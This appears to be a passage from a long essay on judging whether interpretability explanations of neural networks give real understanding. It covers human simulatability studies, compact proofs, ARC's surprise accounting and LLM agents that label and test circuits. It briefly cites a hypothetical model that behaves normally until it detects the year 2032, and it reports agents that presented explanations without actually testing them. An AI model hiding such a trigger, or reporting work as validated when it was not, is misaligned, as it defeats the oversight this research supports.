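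These gains are not comparable with the volunteers' two points, because the language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the weaker model attempted 44 per cent of the questions without explanations and 77 per cent with them, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81 to 85 per cent. Most of the improvement came from answering more questions. The language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time.

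*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more basic problem. The experiments used models that classify texts by, for example, the profession of the person in a biography or the emotion in a comment. A language model, called the simulator, had to predict how the classifier would sort new texts. It sometimes saw examples of the classifier's past decisions, explanations of them, or both.

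Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier had sorted wrongly. A simulator that always gave the right class would therefore agree with the classifier only half the time. But on several sets of texts, simulators scored above 70 per cent when they had seen only the task and the names of the classes. To score 70 per cent, a simulator that agrees with all the classifier's correct decisions must also make 40 per cent of its mistakes:

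0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulator predicted the classifier's behaviour fairly well without any explanation of it. Presumably, some of the same texts are hard for both.

Adding explanations made only small differences for three of the four simulators, and the fourth did not follow this pattern. The quality of the explanations often seemed to matter little. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another used words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which it presented as evidence against the class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method.

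Poché and colleagues hypothesize that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and bypass the explanations, but say their results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The hypothesis fits their finding that explanations helped most on a difficult task, where the simulator had to distinguish feelings such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", does not fully solve this problem. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation that only named the class the classifier had chosen. It got the best scores of all because the simulator could learn from it that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", even though it contained no information about how the classifier recognises a surgeon.

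People can take the same shortcuts, so the results of human studies may be misleading too. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, as well as an explanation that only gives away the labels. If a serious explanation doesn't score higher than that one, its score is no evidence that it helps anyone understand the classifier.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

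General knowledge helps much less in predicting what happens when researchers alter a network's internal parts. Knowing that Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't tell a person what the model will say when its "say a capital" features are turned off. Someone who predicts the result correctly has probably used the explanation and understood how at least one of its parts depends on another.

A reader can still pass a test like this with little understanding. They could replace all the labels in the Dallas diagram with letters and follow the arrows. If an arrow runs from A to B, suppressing A should lower B. This gives the right answer for "Dallas" and "Texas" without any idea of what the features represent. A better question would ask which words the model will produce, or what happens when researchers suppress two parts at once. Questions about cases where the explanation and common sense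 disagree are also useful. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted that their model would close long nested lists incorrectly, though it had learned to close lists and most people would expect it to succeed.

A correct prediction may also be less informative about the network than it seems. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues studied experiments that change an activation along a single direction, which researchers take to represent something such as a person's name. They argued that such a change can alter the output in the predicted way by activating a normally dormant pathway. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to store the information.

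Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their method. If they are right, the problem is less common than it first appeared. A reviewer can still reasonably ask whether an intervention puts the network into a state it would reach on ordinary text.

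### Repairing or editing the network

A person who understands a mechanism should often be able to say how to fix it. The bracket circuit, for example, fails on long nested lists because its depth signal is an average. A reader who understands this could suggest replacing the average with a total, and could predict that brackets from earlier, finished lists would then add to the total unless something subtracted the closing brackets.

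A successful repair shows that the person found a change that works. Someone could fix the same fault by training the model on thousands of long nested lists, without knowing that the circuit uses an average. The repair is better evidence of understanding if the person also predicted what else would change.

Editing can succeed even when it ignores researchers' beliefs about the mechanism. In 2023 Hase and colleagues studied methods for changing a single fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands. They found that other researchers' interventions to work out which layers store a fact were of almost no use in choosing which layer to edit. A reviewer should therefore not treat a successful edit as confirmation of the explanation that inspired it.

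### Rebuilding the mechanism by hand

The most demanding of these tests is to rebuild the mechanism from the explanation alone. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network, that respond to curves facing in particular directions.

A short piece of a curve looks almost like a straight line, and the direction of that line turns gradually along the curve. Cammarata and colleagues found that the network uses this. Earlier neurons detect lines and simpler curves. A curve neuron adds the evidence from those whose direction fits its own curve at each position, and subtracts the evidence from those whose direction doesn't. Tens of thousands of weights carry out this procedure, but a few sentences can describe it.

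The researchers then set the weights of new neurons by hand, following this description. These neurons responded to curves in much the same way as the trained ones. This is strong evidence of understanding because a vague explanation does not give enough information to choose the weights. For example, an explanation that left out how the network rejects lines in the wrong direction would probably lead to neurons that respond to many things besides curves.

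A person could cheat by copying the trained weights, or by adjusting their own until the curve detector worked, without knowing why it works. So a reviewer needs to know how the person chose the weights as well as how the finished neurons perform.

An honest rebuild could also work differently from the original. Somani's rebuilt network closes quotation marks correctly, but the original did the task another way. Cammarata and colleagues had less reason to worry about this because they read the procedure from the trained weights before copying it. Rebuilding also shows only that the builder understands. A reviewer who reads about the artificial curve neurons and sees that they work has checked a result, but may be unable to build such a neuron.

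Curves are also unusually easy to specify. A researcher can draw a curve at any angle and calculate which lines it contains. Nobody has a comparable formula for text about Texas, so writing the weights of a "Texas" feature by hand would be much harder.

### What a study of circuit explanations would have to measure

Participants in the human studies above read explanations of individual answers, such as shaded tables and written reasons. None read a circuit explanation, which is longer, more technical and about internal parts that most people have never heard of. The results are a reason to distrust readers' confidence in circuit explanations, but they don't show how well people understand them.

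To find out, researchers could start with a network whose circuit they know well, such as the bracket circuit, and randomly divide participants into four groups:

- The first would read the full explanation.
- The second would read the same claims about individual parts in a random order, without the claim about how they combine.
- The third would see only examples of what the network does.
- The fourth would read a plausible but false explanation.

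Everyone would then predict the network's output on new inputs, including some it gets wrong, and the results of interventions the materials did not mention. They would rate their confidence before and after seeing their scores. If the first group did no better than the second, the organisation claim would have added nothing these questions could measure. If the first group did no better than the third, its members might have been relying on general knowledge.

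The fourth group would help separate two kinds of error. People who understood the false explanation should make the wrong predictions it implies, while people who were guessing should make more varied mistakes. If the fourth group was as confident as the first, readers could not tell a true explanation from a false one by how well they felt they understood it.

The study should include both interpretability researchers and people such as regulators. To reliably detect an improvement from about 61 to 66 per cent on yes-or-no questions, it would need roughly 1,500 independent answers in each group, about twice as many as Hong and Roth had in each phase. The real number would be higher because answers from the same person are not fully independent.

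## Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Testing people is slow, and the result depends on who takes the test. Some researchers have proposed a measure that doesn't require test subjects. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well, and the proof should take less work than running the network on every possible input. A shorter proof, or one of the same length that guarantees better performance, would then be a sign that they know more.

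Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small networks. Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a calculation, *C*, that takes a network's weights and produces a number. The other is an argument, which people write only once, that for every network *M* of the same design

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

Running the calculation on a particular network then gives a bound, an accuracy the network is certain to reach. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

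Proving that a network is at least 0 per cent accurate takes no work. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this can take an enormous amount of computing. A compact proof falls between these extremes. To write one, researchers keep the parts of the network that their explanation describes and allow for whatever values in the rest would reduce accuracy the most. The usual tests of a circuit instead replace the unexplained parts with zeros or averages.

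A false explanation therefore produces a bound that is weak but still valid. When Wu and colleagues wrote proofs for their group networks, they explicitly required the calculation to return a valid bound even if it is given a wrong explanation.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no neuron layers. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

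The researchers worked out the mechanism from the weights. The head divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the model normally outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

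In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 is two steps above the 38, so it gets about 3.4 × 3.4 ≈ 12 times as much attention, while the 12 and the 7 get practically none. The 40 gets about 92 per cent of the attention and the 38 about 8 per cent, and the network outputs 40. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53 per cent and the 39s share the rest. Someone who understands the mechanism can therefore tell that close numbers are the difficult cases. They can also expect trouble when all four numbers are very small, because the copying is unreliable below about 7, but this affects only about one sequence in 8,000.

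### How the mechanism removes cases

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 different proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The average results for some of them were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic proof | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic proof | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² (4 million) |
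| The same, with less calculation spent on attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude simplification of the direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The cubic proof is named for how its work grows, with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. It relies on the network having a single attention head. The head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. To show that the network is right about 12, 40, 7, 38, it is therefore enough to show that it is right about simpler sequences that still have 40 as the largest number and 38 as the last, and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 7.

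The researchers check about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, with a few variations of each, instead of all 16.8 million sequences. They don't check different orders separately, because order has so little effect that they can assume the worst order every time. They also calculate what each part of the network contributes once and reuse the results, which saves much more work.

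The sub-cubic proof removes the third number as well. To do this, the researchers need to know that attention rises with size. If every other number is at least 5 below the largest, each gets less than 1/480 as much attention as the largest, so it hardly matters which numbers they are. The researchers can check all the possibilities together by assuming the most harmful contribution any of them could make. That leaves at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of a largest and a last number, again with a few variations.

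The drawback is that the researchers count the network as wrong on any sequence with a closer number, even though it usually gets those right. With a gap of 5, they would count about 23 per cent of all sequences as wrong, so the bound could not be higher than 77 per cent. With a smaller gap, they would automatically count fewer sequences as wrong, but the smaller numbers could then get more attention and the network would more often fail in the worst case. The actual proofs use different gaps for different combinations.

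These savings matter more for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. Running a network on every sequence of 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent. Testing a sample of sequences gave a better estimate, 99.5 per cent, but a sample can't rule out that the true accuracy is lower.

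### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much knowledge of the mechanism a proof uses. They defined a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free values someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure is right. A lower number means that the proof uses more of the explanation.

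Running the network on every sequence assumes nothing about its structure. Each of the 64⁴ sequences has 64 output scores, so the unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof treats the network as five tables. Three are 64 by 64, and the two that deal with positions are 64 by 4 or 4 by 64. Together they have 12,800 entries, so the unexplained dimensionality is about 2¹⁴. For the sub-cubic proofs, it is about 2¹³ or 2¹².

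Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. It is partly built in, because the calculation has to process every value that the explanation doesn't supply, and those operations lengthen the proof.

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the mechanism gave worse bounds. But among proofs of the same type, the bound was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, several proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size. This is nearly true, since the main pattern in the attention table is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this variation accounted for about 41 per cent of the differences in the bound.

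Gross and colleagues explain that any summary of a network loses some detail unless the network is perfectly compressible, so a shorter proof will usually give a weaker guarantee even if the understanding behind it is good. Neither a proof's length nor its bound therefore measures understanding by itself. Running the network on every sequence gives the best possible bound and uses no understanding, while the shortest proof guarantees only 0 per cent accuracy. A fair comparison between proofs has to hold either length or bound roughly fixed and compare the other.

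### How small errors ruin a guarantee

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. Each is close to a simple pattern, plus a small error with no recognised structure. A very short proof would keep the four simple patterns and bound the errors. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

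This is because a proof has to cover the worst way the errors could combine. Suppose we add 100 errors, each +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size. But unless researchers can show that the errors don't all have the same sign, they have to allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, the errors from one layer also pass into the next, where they can grow.

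Researchers can avoid some of this loss when they know how two parts are related. Suppose, for example, that one part of a network adds 5 to the correct answer's score when the largest number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The two always cancel, but someone who assumes the worst about each part separately will allow for a loss of 10. Gross and colleagues moved the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst case, which raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations and the same unexplained dimensionality.

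Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation, which a person could follow, of why random errors don't build up. If so, a complete and accurate account of everything meaningful in a large network could still be useless for proving anything about it.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded this work but doesn't think people will ever prove guarantees for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard because a proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones.

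Mathematicians have similar trouble proving that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but almost everyone would guess so, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than another. ARC wants to reason about networks this way. A *heuristic explanation* gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. If someone later points out more structure, the guess changes.

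Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. When they find that a simple curve detector feeds a more complicated one, they assume that no other neuron cancels the simple detector's effect, unless someone has found one that does. A proof would have to show that no such neuron exists.

ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates of the network's accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proofs' bounds are, but unlike the bounds, they could be too high.

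### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation proves nothing, so its quality needs a different measure. Hilton proposes counting how surprising the network's behaviour still is once someone has the explanation, and adding the surprise in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and a one-in-eight event has 3. The terms play the same roles as the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but because they share a unit, people can add them and compare explanations by the total.

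Hilton's example is a circuit of logical gates with 8 inputs, each true or false. There are 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the circuit outputs "true" for every one of them. It has a top half and a bottom half, which an "or" gate joins at the end. The pattern that explains the result is that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. In miniature, the top might be "*a* and *b*", and the bottom "not *a*, or not *b*". One of the two is always true, so joining them with "or" always gives "true". Someone could discover this in stages:

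| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the "not" gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so specifying all 256 takes 256 bits. An "or" gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so describing the last gate takes 1 bit and reduces the bits needed for the outputs to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25. Describing the pattern of "not" gates takes another 15 bits and is hardly worth including by itself. Together with the last pattern, which takes 7 more bits, it explains the behaviour completely.

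This measure also works for facts that follow no rule, such as the list of state capitals. If no other explanation of a network has a lower total than a table of everything the network memorised, the table is a good enough explanation.

The totals depend on which alternatives people consider. Noticing the "or" gate counts as 1 bit only because Hilton treats "and" and "or" as the only options. If the gate could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, noticing it would count as 4 bits. In a real network the alternatives are much less clear, and researchers haven't found a principled way to choose them.

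ARC has applied the measure to tiny trained networks. It says that people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and two input numbers, the researchers predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Their explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits, made up of:

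- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and whether some of them were larger than 1.
- 4 bits for comparing pairs of numbers that determine the output.
- 22 bits for two pairs of numbers that were equal to within about 1 part in 2,000.

The researchers think this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, and that they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights too. They don't fully understand the next network they studied closely, which has 432 weights.

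### Understanding without an understander

People found all of these explanations, but ARC doesn't think people need to. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher writes that the structures in neural networks will generally be too complex for people to fully understand. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC aims to have a program read the explanation and use it to estimate how the network will behave.

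One reason to want this is that some failures are too rare to find by testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about a million runs, 3 million in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this only by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

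ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that there is always an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing with the same computing time. Random testing with *n* runs has an expected squared error of

variance of the output ÷ *n*

so the program should do at least this well in the time that *n* runs take. The program also has to work "mechanistically", which means roughly that it can't assume that the inputs it hasn't tried are like those it has. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, a statistician would guess that the output is always 1. ARC's program shouldn't guess this unless the explanation gives it a reason. ARC's researcher says that sampling shows that there is a reason for the result without showing what the reason is. This is close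 to the difference between checking a claim and understanding why it is true.

An explanation could simply state the average output, and the program would repeat it. To prevent this, ARC asks about a randomly chosen part of the network's behaviour, so that a single stored answer is not enough. This is much like asking the memoriser about an experiment that isn't on the list. Judged by its ability to answer new questions, a program that passed would have much of the predictor's understanding, even if nobody could follow how it got its answers.

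ARC has made more progress with networks that have random weights than with trained ones. By 2026 it had a method that estimates the average output of random networks made of layers of neurons more efficiently than sampling does, and it had launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its methods. Training adds structure, and ARC doesn't yet know in general how to find that structure or express it in a useful form. In a personal account on ARC's blog, one of its researchers writes that they have no non-trivial example of this kind that they fully understand, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

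The same researcher points out that it might be impossible in practice to recover how a finished network works from its weights alone, because cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from the code than from running it. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. If this recording is necessary, even a highly skilled reviewer couldn't produce the explanation from the finished network alone.

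### Whether a short proof is understanding

The best argument for using proofs to measure understanding is that it is hard to build a proof on a vague explanation. To calculate a bound, researchers have to say exactly how the parts combine and what happens to everything they left out. Tests of separate parts often miss these claims about organisation and coverage. The earlier explanations of the group networks had passed many tests of their parts, but neither gave a useful bound. The measure also favours compression, which is what understanding consists of on Wilkenfeld's account.

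Trying to write a proof can also reveal a gap in an explanation that a reader wouldn't notice. The description "the head copies the numbers it attends to" leaves out how the head can copy all 64 possible numbers when the network represents them in only 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues couldn't explain this, so they couldn't shorten that part of the calculation and had to multiply out the matrices in full.

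But a short proof may use little of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a useful bound generally requires explaining the causes inside a network. The cubic proof, however, guarantees 95.31 per cent accuracy without using the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. Gross and colleagues say that most of the insight in their longer proofs is more general, for example that the network's behaviour varies more in one respect than in another. Only the shortest proofs use what they would describe as the way the network picks out the largest number, and those proofs give much weaker bounds.

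A machine might also find a short proof that nobody can follow. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks explanations, finding one is a search problem with a goal that a computer can easily evaluate. A search for the shortest proof does not favour steps that make sense to people. The result could score better than any proof a researcher wrote, yet readers might have to trust the computer's check, as mathematicians did when they accepted the four-colour theorem because a computer had checked the cases.

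Researchers can also learn something about a network without being able to estimate its accuracy well. The 432-weight network in *AlgZoo* has 16 neurons, and the researchers worked out roughly what five of them do. One keeps track of the largest number in the list so far, leaving out the most recent. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained network. Most people would say that they understood something important. But they could not use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as random testing does, and they could not match most of its neurons to those in the network they built. ARC concludes that the explanation is incomplete. That seems right, but if we measured understanding only by the estimate, the researchers would get little or no credit for what they had learned.

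The score also depends on how good people are at writing proofs. Gross and colleagues doubled the sub-cubic bound by finding a better way to combine facts about the network, not by discovering a new part of its mechanism. Someone with the same understanding of the network but less mathematical skill would have reported a bound half as large.

A bound also gives only a minimum for the network's accuracy. Suppose researchers force the head to give all its attention to the 12 in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38. Someone who knows the mechanism would predict that the network will now answer 12, but someone who has only the cubic proof could check all 34 million of its operations without being able to predict this. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence that an explanation has captured something real about a network, but finding out whether a particular reviewer understands the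 explanation still requires asking the reviewer.

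## Explanations written and checked by language models

In most of the cases so far, people labeled and grouped the features, wrote the explanation and decided which experiments to run. Language models can now do all of this, and researchers have a strong reason to let them, because a person can take hours to read a single attribution graph. But when a language model does the work, there may be nobody who has looked at the features and can answer questions about them, as there normally is when a person makes the diagram by hand.

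### From a traced circuit to written labels

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate the work between tracing a circuit and presenting a labelled diagram. It works on the model's own neurons, and has four steps:

1. **Attribution.** ADAG scores each neuron by *a* × *g*, where *a* is its activation and *g* is how quickly the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens would change if *a* changed. It keeps the neurons whose score is above 0.5 per cent of that combined total.
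2. **Profiles.** For each remaining neuron, ADAG calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each of the five candidate outputs.
3. **Clustering.** ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles into supernodes. The researchers choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the state-capitals study.
4. **Description.** One language model writes several descriptions of a group. Another reads each description and tries to predict the group's profile from it. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions, and a further model shortens it to a label of one to three words.

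The clustering step uses a formula that penalises a mismatch on either side. If *A* is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and *B* the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

2*AB* / (*A* + *B*)

With *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions therefore score 0 and should end up in different groups.

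Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight supernodes that people had already drawn for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. An expert and a language model each described the supernodes, and another language model scored the descriptions by how well it could predict the profiles from them. The expert's descriptions and the model's scored about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the model's scored higher on outputs (0.81 to 0.65). The model had an advantage because it made 20 attempts at each description and kept the best. The score also measures how useful a description is to a language model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) relies on similar tests and leaves open how well they measure what people can interpret.

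Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on questions about state capitals. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas question. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" (93.4 per cent). Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. They conclude that their results, obtained without human involvement, match those of the earlier study by people.

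The "Texas" answer suggests that the model has the state available when it names the capital. But of the 25 groups switched off on this prompt, only one has "Texas" in its label, and that label also includes "Dallas". The hand-drawn supernodes kept the two separate. Merging them hides the step from city to state, which a reviewer needs to see to tell two-step reasoning from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Switching off the merged group would weaken "Austin" in either case.

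The labels also look tidier than the descriptions behind them. The input description for one group begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader", but its label is "North Carolina". Another group is called "Huntington state names" in one table of the paper and "West North" in another. The diagram shows neither the nonsense word nor the inconsistent names.

### High scores without a mechanism

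Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, described each feature in a graph and then sorted the descriptions into groups, for 3 to 61 cents per graph. They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to it, or the five texts among ten that activated its features.

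| Who made the groups | Picked the right feature | Picked the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's lead in the first test is unsurprising, because it formed its groups by matching descriptions and the test also consists of matching descriptions. It did as well as people on texts. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it produced a group for the state or country that was the intermediate step in the reasoning. Suppressing those groups made the right answer less likely.

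On about 200 addition problems, the same method produced 1,885 labelled groups, and only 12 of the labels named anything like a method of adding. About two thirds named something on the surface of the problem, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the language model picked the right feature 87 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the network works. Their method also ignores the arrows between features, so it has little chance of finding how the features are organised. A reviewer who saw only the scores would have thought the explanations of addition were about as good as those of capitals.

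Reviewers can inspect labels more easily when a language model plays a smaller part in producing them. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a language model only to write a handful of variations on the original prompt. Fixed rules then label each feature by how it responds to those variations. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on the word "is", which leaves its role unclear. On the variations, it is most active on whichever word comes just before "capital", so the rules label it 'Say (capital)'. A reviewer who doubts a label can look up the threshold that produced it.

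Birardi and Paulo tested the groups with swaps like the California one. They tried to change the model's answer from each of the 49 other state capitals to Austin. This worked for 40 capitals with their own groups for Texas and for 38 with groups that people had drawn. Random features never worked. They counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, which favours both methods. Across all pairs of American states, their method succeeded in 72.8 per cent of swaps, compared with 77.8 per cent for book authors, 41.7 per cent for company founders and 18.9 per cent for painters.

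### Agents that run the experiments

People chose the interventions in these studies, but an agent, a language model that can write and run code in a loop, can choose its own. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well agents do this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It has 84 small networks that researchers trained to follow known programs, so an agent's explanation can be compared with the right one. The circuits have 163 parts in all, about two each, and every part has a written description and one of five role tags.

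The agent receives the circuit and some examples of what the network does. It then works on one part at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the part, for example by recording its activations.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It plans an intervention, states which results would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the experiment and decides.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to three in total.

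After working through all the parts, it gives each a tag and a description, and says what task the whole circuit performs.

One network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An agent observed that the output of the first neuron layer differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and guessed that the layer detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the layer's activations between the two kinds of token, and predicted that the network would then treat "x" tokens as other tokens and vice versa.

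Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions of parts (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests, on 17 parts (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

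An agent that always chose the most common tag would be right 44 per cent of the time. Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counted. Their judgements agreed well with people's on a sample.

Khan and colleagues found that reliable validation was the main obstacle. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but their tests were often incomplete or crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half its code failed. If an agent used up its three attempts, its last hypothesis stayed in the explanation as tentative. A reviewer needs to know which claims are tentative, and Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed experiments visible.

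The quality of an explanation is a poor guide to whether anyone tested it. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing the steps. It described the task correctly 76.7 per cent of the time, as often as the structured agent running on the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

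Success on the benchmark may not carry over to ordinary networks either. On a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, people judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

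Another disadvantage of using published circuits from ordinary networks as tests is that the agent may have read about them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, and it seemed competitive with the experts. But the model showed signs of having memorised at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the experts' labels were also doubtful, so an agent that disagrees with a published label is not always wrong. For example, other researchers had called one attention head a "previous-token head", but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

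*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by examining the code as well as the written account, whereas the checklist tool of Lan and colleagues judges only the text. Across 30 pieces of research, some by people and some by AI agents, the agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. However, a reviewer who uses the agent has to trust its report too, and if the same language model wrote the explanation and checked it, both could contain the same mistake.

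### Taking a model's word for it

Suppose an agent summarises the Dallas circuit for a reviewer by saying that the model works out the state and then names its capital, and that experiments confirmed both steps. The reviewer can understand this in seconds and could predict the result of the California swap. Unlike the memoriser, who had all the evidence but didn't grasp how it fitted together, this reviewer has none of the evidence and believes the claim about how the circuit is organised because of what the agent wrote.

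Philosophers call this basis for belief "testimony". People know many things through it, including their own dates of birth. David Hume thought trusting testimony is reasonable because experience shows that it is usually accurate. Thomas Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. On most accounts, a reader can gain knowledge from a report if it is true, its source is reliable on the subject and the reader has no good reason to distrust it. Hume's followers also require the reader to have some evidence that the source is reliable.

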